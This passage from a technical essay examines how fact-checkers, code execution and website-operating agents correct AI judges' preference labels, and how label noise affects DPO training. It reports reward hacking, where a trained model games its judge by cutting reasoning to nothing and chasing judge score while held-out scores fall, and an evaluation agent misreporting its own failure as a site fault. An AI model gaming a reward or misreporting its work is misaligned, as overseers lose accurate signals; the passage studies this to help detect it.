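At most 12 of the 30 labels were wrong because of the tools, since the original judge also got the other 18 wrong. Better routing alone would have helped even less, because in six of the nine cases with an unsuitable tool, the fallback judge would have given the same wrong label. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, and the researchers chose only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often the tools helped.

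The checks can also make labels worse on related tasks, as the code tool did on HumanEval. The fact-checker did slightly better than the original judges on short answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

### When the right label is a refusal

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house while the neighbour is away. Response A refuses. Response B gives accurate instructions for picking the lock. The label should favour A, but the Evaluation Agent could choose B as follows:

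1. The router finds facts to check in Response B and none in Response A, so the system tosses a coin between the fallback judge and the tools.
2. If it chooses the tools, the fact-checker searches for B's claims about locks and marks them as true.
3. The final model reads one response with a row of green ticks and another with none, and chooses B.

Every search result in this example is correct, so a more accurate fact-checker would not help.

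Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a safety tool that detects prompts where a refusal is probably the better response. It could be a small classifier or a separate question to a language model. The tool would be relevant to many of their test pairs, since 740 of the 1,554 came from safety datasets. It could also correct pairs that the fallback judge gets wrong. TIR-Judge's training discourages tool calls on safety prompts, but that alone would not correct those pairs.

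A safety tool needs its own test for harm because harmless questions can sound violent. "How do I kill a Python process?" is an ordinary programming question, and a refusal would be the worse response.

### One property among several

A fact-checker measures accuracy, and a set of tests measures whether a program works. People may also care about a response's clarity, relevance, tone and helpfulness. In each hypothetical example below, the label could be wrong even if the check works perfectly.

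**Two correct responses.** Both programs compute the median correctly, but one has clear variable names and the other is a single unreadable line. Both pass the tests, so the tests cannot show which is better. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that judging only correctness can miss what makes a correct response excellent.

A pass-or-fail check cannot rank two incorrect responses. If one program fails only on an empty list and another crashes on every input, the check rejects both, although the first needs only a small repair. Counting the tests each program passes would usually help, but the count depends on the choice of tests. If the right answer to most of them is "no", a program that always prints "no" will score well.

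**A minor error in the more useful response.** A user in Edinburgh wants to spend an afternoon at the Forth Bridge. Response A gives a good route, a place to eat and the best viewpoint, but says the bridge opened in 1889 instead of 1890. Response B says only that the bridge is west of the city. The fact-checker finds an error only in A, but most visitors would be better off with A. If A had given the wrong time for the last train home, that error could matter more than the rest of the response.

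Some pairs differ mainly in tone. For example, a bank customer asks how to close the account of a parent who has just died. Both responses list the right documents, but one reads like a demand for payment. A fact-checker does not measure kindness, and may score the cold response higher if it contains an extra correct detail.

**Disagreement between people.** One reader wants a two-line answer and another wants the background. Checking more facts will not settle which is better.

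### Should correctness override everything else?

The main argument for letting correctness decide is that judges tend to give it too little weight. If a judge can trade accuracy against style, the surface cues that made the check necessary can influence the label again. Users can see that an answer is dull or badly organised, but they may not notice a wrong date or a bug in a program. An override is also easier to audit, because a developer can trace each label to a specific failed check.

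An override treats every error as serious and favors responses that say very little. A response with no factual claims cannot contain a factual error, so "It depends on your circumstances" could beat a detailed answer with one minor error. The override also produces a wrong label whenever a check wrongly fails one response and passes the other.

The strength of these objections depends on how reliable the check is and how many errors change which response is better. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, 65% of VeriScore's rejections were correct. Suppose that a quarter of the real errors are too small to change which response is better. When such a check rejects a claim in the otherwise better response, overriding the label would be right only 49% of the time (0.65 × 0.75), no better than a coin toss.

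Letting a failed check override the model's preference makes more sense for code and mathematics, where a wrong result usually makes the response useless and failing a valid test is strong evidence of one. For long factual answers, the final model should be given the failed claims and judge whether they would mislead the user or affect what the user does. Developers can make this judgment less arbitrary by defining serious errors in advance.

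### Judging websites without using them

A website has to work, but people also care about how it looks and how easy it is to use. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested AI judges on 654 pairs of AI-written websites. Two annotators with software engineering backgrounds used the sites, chose a winner in 545 pairs and recorded the other 109 as ties.

The annotators' guidelines are a compromise between the two positions. They tell annotators to give working functions more weight than looks, unless the user specifically asked for good design, and to choose the better-looking site when both work well.

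The researchers also had models score sites against a checklist, but the weights do not follow the same order. Visible elements have a weight of 3, interactive functions 2 and the site's general purpose 1. A site that fits its purpose, shows every required element and has 40% of its functions working would score 4.8. One that fits its purpose equally well, shows 70% of the elements and has 80% of its functions working would score 4.7.

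GPT-4.1, the best judge, agreed with the annotators on 70.3% of pairs when it compared the code and a screenshot of both sites, while human judges agreed on 84.6%. Most of its evidence came from the code, since it scored 69.6% with the code alone and 60.6% with only the screenshots.

An AI agent that operated the sites also scored 60.6%. This comparison is unfair to the agent because it assessed each site separately, which lowered the other judges' scores too. In a closer comparison, with the same checklist, separate assessments and no ties, the agent scored 70.8%, still below the 73.2% to 75.1% of eight models that did not operate the sites.

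To find out why, the researchers tested whether judges could tell if a particular feature worked. They used 502 tasks, such as clicking a tab and checking that the right page appears. The published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Judge | False passes (broken features accepted) | False fails (working features rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the site | 19% | 30% |
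| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 43% | 10% |

GPT-4.1 could find the code for a feature but could not determine whether the feature worked. The agent often failed to complete a task and reported the failure as a fault in the site. In one case it missed a "regenerate" button in a screenshot and reported that the feature was not available.

Li and colleagues tried accepting an interactive feature if either the agent or a code-reading model accepted it. This raised agreement by only 1.2 points with GPT-4.1 and 1.3 points with DeepSeek V3, or about eight labels in each case.

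Requiring both judges to accept a feature might work better for preference labels, though the researchers did not test this rule. Suppose that a feature works on one site and is broken on the other, that the two judges' errors are independent, and that the system breaks ties at random. Given the error rates in the table, the system would order the sites correctly 71% of the time if either judge could accept the feature, 78% if both had to, and 76% if it used the agent alone.

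### Which disagreements remain

Ties caused more than half of GPT-4.1's errors in the main test. Its score rises to 83.5% when the ties are left out, and the two scores together imply that it recognised only about 5 of the 109 ties. The scoring rule probably caused some of these errors, and operating the sites would not correct it. GPT-4.1 rated each site from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, and the system recorded a tie only if the totals differed by at most one point.

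The AI judges also rejected features that worked as required but had a different name. One checklist required a star rating labelled "Demonstration", and the site had one labelled "Presentation". A human accepted it as equivalent, but the AI judges did not, even though their instructions were to accept equivalent features.

Some disagreement arises because people judge the same pair differently. In a sample of 100 pairs, two annotators working without a checklist gave the same label to 65%, and to 91.3% when ties were excluded, so they mostly disagreed about whether the sites differed meaningfully, not about which was better. With a checklist, they agreed on 92% of pairs, including ties. A checklist makes annotators apply the same criteria, but ordinary users may have different priorities. Without the checklist, the annotators matched the original users' votes on only 77.4% of pairs, with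 ties excluded.

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats users' votes as the correct labels. Its 6,858 pairs come from Code Arena, where people try two AI-built websites and choose the one they prefer. The researchers excluded ties and sites that failed to build. An agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna operated each site for up to 30 steps, and a judge read the code and the record of what happened.

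| Evidence given to Gemini 3 Flash | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a record of the site in use | 69.1% |

The screenshot accounts for 2.0 points of the gain, and operating the site for 1.5. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no significant gain as a judge. The researchers also tested two types of reward model and broke the results down by seven kinds of website, which gave 28 comparisons between the types of evidence in the last two rows. Operating the site gave significantly better results in 14, worse in one and no significant difference in 13. The average gains were largest for simulations and games.

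The improvement in preference labels does not show that the judges became better at finding faults. In a separate experiment on games, a reward model scored 68.6% with code alone and 68.7% when it also received a written record of the agent's actions and reasoning. Replacing that record with video raised the score to 70.2%. The video may have helped by showing faults, such as a broken control, or by showing smoother animation or a more attractive game.

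Chi and colleagues directly tested how well a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, finds faults in games. They used 412 requirements, such as an enemy being defeated when the player jumps on it, which they took from users' complaints and had people verify. Using the game raised the share of broken requirements that the judge identified from 63.0% to 71.1%, so it still missed 29% of them. Its accuracy on working requirements barely changed, from 91.0% to 92.1%. The paper's headline results are the averages of these two rates, 77.0% without using the game and 81.6% with it.

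The researchers did not sort the remaining disagreements with users by cause. Missed faults probably explain some of them, but even a judge that found every fault would still have to predict people's tastes. In WebDevJudge, annotators matched users 77.4% of the time, which suggests that the highest achievable agreement with a single user's vote is fairly low. That figure comes from a small sample of older websites, so it is only a rough guide to how much Gemini's 69.1% could improve.

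### What each check leaves uncorrected

| Kind of error | Check that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or false knowledge | Web search, especially on claims where the responses differ | Claims that no page settles, mistakes that both responses share, and true statements that mislead |
| Miscalculation, or guessing what a program does | Running the program, recomputing the answer, or operating the website | Misread questions, faults that the tests miss, and failures of the tool itself |
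| Reliance on surface cues | Any of these checks, if the responses also differ in something testable | Bias on pairs where both responses pass or both fail |
| Wrong criterion | No external check; clearer instructions or a safety classifier can help | Cases that the instructions do not cover, and prompts that the classifier misreads |
| Disagreement among informed people | None | The disagreement itself, which developers can record as a tie or as a split vote |

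## What validated labels cost and what they change in a trained model

External checks cost money and still leave some labels wrong. How much to spend on checks depends on how much wrong labels harm the trained model. Random errors do much less harm than errors that follow a pattern.

### Random errors and the amount of data

Suppose every label has the same chance e of being wrong. Count a label for the better response as +1 and a label for the worse one as −1. The average label is then

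(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With 30% wrong labels the average is 0.4, and with 21% it is 0.58. Both point the right way, but the weaker signal needs more pairs to stand out. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved that the error of a corrected form of DPO is at most of the order of

(1 / (1 − 2e)) · √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of model parameters. To keep this limit constant as e rises, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)².

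| Correct labels | Average label | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 79% | 0.58 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |

The rise from 70% to 79% in the earlier override example would therefore roughly halve the data needed. This is only a rough guide, because the proof assumes a simple model and a known error rate.

More data does not fully solve the problem for ordinary DPO. If the true probability that people prefer a response is P, the model learns P + (1 − 2P)e, according to a theorem in *ROPO* (2024). When P is 90% and 30% of labels are wrong, the model learns 66%. It still prefers the right response, but too weakly. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this with the loss

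[(1 − e)·L(y, z) − e·L(z, y)] / (1 − 2e)

where L(y, z) is the DPO loss for a label that prefers y to z. Averaged over random errors, it equals the loss on correct labels. The developer has to supply e, which a sample of ground-truth labels can estimate.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong preference labels affect a trained model. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted a chosen share of them, and used DPO to train a small model on the result to write summaries and chat responses. With fewer than 30% wrong labels, another 10 points of error lowered the trained model's win rate over its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% wrong labels but made it worse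 at 50%. Checking labels is therefore likely to help most when the judge is close to guessing.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose a judge is right on only 35% of the pairs where the worse response is longer, which make up a fifth of the data, and on 90% of the rest. Its overall agreement is again 79%. But if a correct label counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the average label on the longer-but-worse pairs is −0.3. More labels of this kind strengthen the model's preference for longer responses.

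A tool can reverse a judge's tendency to favour failing programs. When Findeis and colleagues added the code tool, the Arena-Hard judge's agreement on competition programs rose from 38% to 72%. If a correct label counts as +1 and an incorrect one as −1, the average label rose from −0.24 to 0.44. Ten times as many labels from the original judge would still have favoured the failing programs on average.

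Changing the training loss is a less reliable remedy. The correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applies one error rate to every pair, so it can't reverse labels that are mostly wrong for one group. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr. DPO, a variant for noisy labels that did better than ordinary DPO when the errors were random. But when *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels based on response length, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO once at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

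Results for other variants are mixed. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the corrected loss removed most of ordinary DPO's excess error, both with random flips and with flips that depended on features of the pair. But the researchers tuned every method on clean validation data. cDPO, a simpler variant that softens every label, did worse than ordinary DPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of labels in a set of safety pairs and found the corrected loss and cDPO only slowed the decline. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise calls them moderately resilient when the chance of an error depends on the pair.

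### How good does a check have to be?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied a related kind of training, in which a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass unit tests. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 attempts at a time on each problem. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of 16 attempts together, with probability p, then evaluated the trained model on 90 other problems with accurate tests.

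| Share of groups reversed | Change in average score from accurate rewards |
|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | Less than 1 point |
| 25% | −1.4 points |
| 30% | −2.0 points |

The baseline, trained with accurate rewards, scored 89.0% on average. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one. Performance fell sharply beyond 30% noise. The best score in each run averaged 8 points below the baseline at 40% noise and 30 points below it at 50%.

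Reversing all the results for a group reverses the direction of its training update, so the average update shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 2p. Flipping individual test results seemed to do more harm, though only two runs tested this. When the researchers flipped 10% of individual results, the best score was 85.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

These experiments don't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so a result that was reversed on one pass was usually right on the next. In a fixed set of preference labels, a wrong label stays wrong on every pass. The researchers also didn't use the controlled errors to test persistent blind spots, such as a check that never tries an empty list. A small test on science questions also showed little harm from 30% noise, but it used only one run per setting.

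In two further runs, a language model predicted the test results without running the code, which is closer to ordinary judging. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%, not far below the 90.0% for accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4%, and the score later fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising.

### Models trained on checked labels

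Peng and colleagues tested whether labels from RewardAgent, their system of checks, would produce a better model than labels from ArmoRM, the reward model inside it. They applied DPO to Zephyr-7B, an open model that had not yet been trained on preference data.

One set of responses came from UltraFeedback, a public collection with four responses to each prompt from various models. For the other set, Zephyr wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. ArmoRM or RewardAgent scored all the responses to a prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the preference pair. The researchers also trained a model on UltraFeedback's original labels, which GPT-4 had written.

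| Training data | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 28.8 | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 labels | 58.7 | 29.3 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, ArmoRM | 58.1 | 29.9 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| UltraFeedback, RewardAgent | 59.1 | 30.5 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 5.8 |
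| Zephyr's responses, ArmoRM | 58.4 | 30.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr's responses, RewardAgent | 59.5 | 31.3 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and the others are percentages. With Zephyr's own responses, RewardAgent's checked labels gave better results than ArmoRM's labels on all seven benchmarks. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the model scored 54.8 before training, 51.6 after training with ArmoRM's labels, and 55.3 with RewardAgent's. The checks therefore prevented a loss of about 3 points but raised the original score by only half a point.

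Both sets of labels improved scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and the model trained on the checked labels scored 5.5 points higher than the other. The published table has no error bars. With 541 prompts, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points if the two models had answered separate sets of prompts, but it is probably smaller because they answered the same ones.

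The UltraFeedback results are weaker. Checked labels did no better than ArmoRM's on TruthfulQA, CELLO (a test of complex instructions) or MT-Bench. Peng and colleagues write that RewardAgent's labels consistently beat the original GPT-4 labels, but training on RewardAgent's labels led to lower scores than training on GPT-4's on CELLO and MT-Bench. One possible reason for the difference between the two sources is that UltraFeedback's responses come from models of unequal quality, so even a plain reward model can often pick the better one. In the other source, all eight responses come from one model and have a similar style, so a factual error or a broken instruction is more likely to decide between them.

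RewardAgent again took its facts from the language model's memory, so the results are not evidence that web search helps. This version also used Llama 3 8B, the weaker router, so a stronger model might have produced better labels.

Hu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with OpenReward, their judge that searches for evidence. They used it to choose preferred and rejected responses from UltraFeedback, then trained two Qwen2.5 models on those choices with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on choices by RM-R1, a judge without search.

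| Model | Labels | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 32.19% | 38.17% | 42.33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | RM-R1 | 32.07% | 38.23% | 43.69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | OpenReward | 34.03% | 38.60% | 44.56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.04% | 48.55% | 50.19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RM-R1 | 41.00% | 48.81% | 51.53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenReward | 43.33% | 50.63% | 50.12% |

OpenReward's labels gave the best score in five of the six comparisons. The exception is TriviaQA with the 7B model, where they brought no improvement and RM-R1's labels gave a score 1.4 points higher. This is surprising for a judge that can look up facts, and it contradicts the paper's claim of consistent improvements. The headline gain of 4.57% for the 7B model is relative to its starting average and equals 2.1 percentage points.

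On UltraFeedback, OpenReward chose the correct response 75.18% of the time and RM-R1 68.87%, a much smaller gap than on OpenReward's own kind of pairs. GPT-4 probably chose the labels treated as correct in UltraFeedback, so these scores may not measure factual accuracy well. The two judges were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from search.

### Training against a judge's blind spots

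Training rewards a model only for what the judge or check can measure. If the judge ignores a fault, training does not discourage it. If the judge gives higher scores for a harmless habit, such as a friendly opening sentence, training can spread that habit to tasks where it does not belong.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes such side effects in detail. The researchers work at Gnani.AI, which develops models for Indian languages. For an experimental branch that the company did not release, two models wrote responses to prompts in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, and Gemini Flash labelled 98,327 pairs. The researchers trained a 26-billion-parameter judge largely on these labels, then used it to train a chat model.

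The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, while a judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3%. But the researchers did not compare its judgments with the preferences of people who speak the languages. A judge trained on another model's labels can copy that model's errors, and testing it against more of that model's labels would not reveal them.

Training against the judge raised the chat model's score by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and by 8.8 points on MMLU-Pro. It also damaged two skills:

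- **Extracting answers from a text.** Scores fell by 24 to 38 points. The model often still found the answer but wrapped it in a sentence, when the task called for the bare words.
- **Translation.** Scores fell by 17 points on a measure of overlap with reference translations. When the task called for English, the share of responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the source text instead.

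The training reward already included a term for consistent script, so a check for a property may not cover every case.

The model's reasoning, which the judge could not see, also changed. When the researchers added a bonus for short reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. Setting a target length cut reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition by more than 25 points. The researchers settled on a penalty that applies only when reasoning exceeds a generous length limit.

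Developers can detect such effects by keeping some checks out of training. If the training reward rises while scores on these held-out checks fall, the model may be learning to satisfy the judge at the expense of the task. Plesner and colleagues saw this pattern with the 4-billion-parameter judge they tested, although they point out that the two scores came from different problems. A held-out check becomes less independent once developers use it to choose between versions of the model, so they need new checks from time to time. People should also read a random sample of responses and some of the highest-scoring ones, because a check measures only the faults its designers thought of.

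Raj and colleagues recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks by training the model to imitate its earlier version. This training also had drawbacks, including a 4.8-point drop on school mathematics in Indian languages.

An earlier attempt to mix in program-checked tasks failed. The program scored 16 attempts at each problem, and if all passed or all failed, there was nothing to learn from. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this is

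p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 0.95 it is 44%, and at p = 0.5 it is nearly zero. The system discarded 35% to 49% of the checked groups, so they made up about 20% of training instead of the planned 30%. Preference pairs have the same problem. When both responses pass or both fail, the developer pays for the check but gets no label.

### Cost per corrected label

A simple measure of a check's cost is

(model calls + searches + run time + human review) / (labels fixed − labels broken)

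where the top line is the extra spending on top of the original judge. If a check breaks as many labels as it fixes, it is not worth buying at any price.

At illustrative prices of $0.002 per model call and $0.01 per search, checking every fact in the Leaning Tower of Pisa pair would cost at least $0.74, for 140 calls and 46 searches. Checking only the contradiction would cost $0.016, for three calls and one search. If each method corrected a net 15 labels per 100 pairs, each corrected label would cost at least $4.93 when checking every fact and $0.11 when checking only the contradiction.

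For code, the checking model often costs more to run than the sandbox. At $1 per million tokens, a model that writes 30,000 tokens per program would cost $0.06 per pair of programs, while a few seconds of processor time costs far less.

Comparing every pair among 16 responses to a prompt takes 120 judge calls. Raj and colleagues arranged the responses in a ring and compared only neighbours, which takes 16. Each response appears first in one comparison and second in the other, so order bias tends to cancel out.

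The next table compares four ways to improve 1,000 labels from a judge that is right 70% of the time. It assumes that:

- a check costs $0.10 per pair, covers 600 pairs and is right on 85% of them;
- running the judge in the other order costs $10 in total and flags half of the covered pairs as uncertain;
- the judge is right on 55% of the flagged pairs and 85% of the other covered pairs;
- a stronger judge costs $0.05 per pair and is right 80% of the time;
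- the judge's errors and the check's errors are independent.

The last column, n(1 − 2e)², gives the number of perfectly labelled pairs that would provide about the same signal if the errors are random.

| Method | Extra cost | Net labels corrected | Cost per corrected label | Correct labels | Equivalent perfect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | $0 | 0 | None | 70% of 1,000 | 160 |
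| Check all covered pairs | $60 | 90 | $0.67 | 79% of 1,000 | 336 |
| Check only uncertain pairs | $40 | 90 | $0.44 | 79% of 1,000 | 336 |
| Use a stronger judge | $50 | 100 | $0.50 | 80% of 1,000 | 360 |
| Discard disagreements | $60 | 0 | Not applicable | 81% of 784 | 306 |

Checking only the uncertain pairs gives the same gain for less money, because the judge is as accurate as the check when it is confident. However, the errors it makes on confident pairs may be the most harmful ones. Reversing the order of the two responses won't flag a pair as uncertain if length misled the judge, since the longer response is still longer. Developers should also check a random sample of the confident labels.

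The stronger judge could be much better value than it appears in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 beat Claude Haiku 5.5 by 24.6 points on JudgeBench, and a gain of that size would correct 246 labels per 1,000, at $0.20 per corrected label. The advantage disappears when both judges lack a fact they need, such as the result of yesterday's election.

Discarding pairs on which the judge and the check disagree gives the highest share of correct labels, but less total signal than following the check, which is usually right on those pairs. Discarding makes more sense when new pairs are cheap, or when neither the judge nor the check is reliable on the disputed pairs. Gao and colleagues found that discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some types of error.

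Human review can cost more than the check itself. Having a person review 50 results at $2 each raises the cost of checking all covered pairs from $0.67 to $1.78 per corrected label. The same review spread over 100,000 pairs would add only about one cent per corrected label.

A fifth option is to buy more labels from the original judge. Matching the signal from checking would take about 2,100 pairs in total. If each new pair costs $0.03 to generate and label, the extra 1,100 would cost $33, less than any method in the table, though training would take longer. The saving depends on the judge's errors being random. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong kind of response, more labels will strengthen that preference in the trained model, and even an expensive check may be the better purchase.
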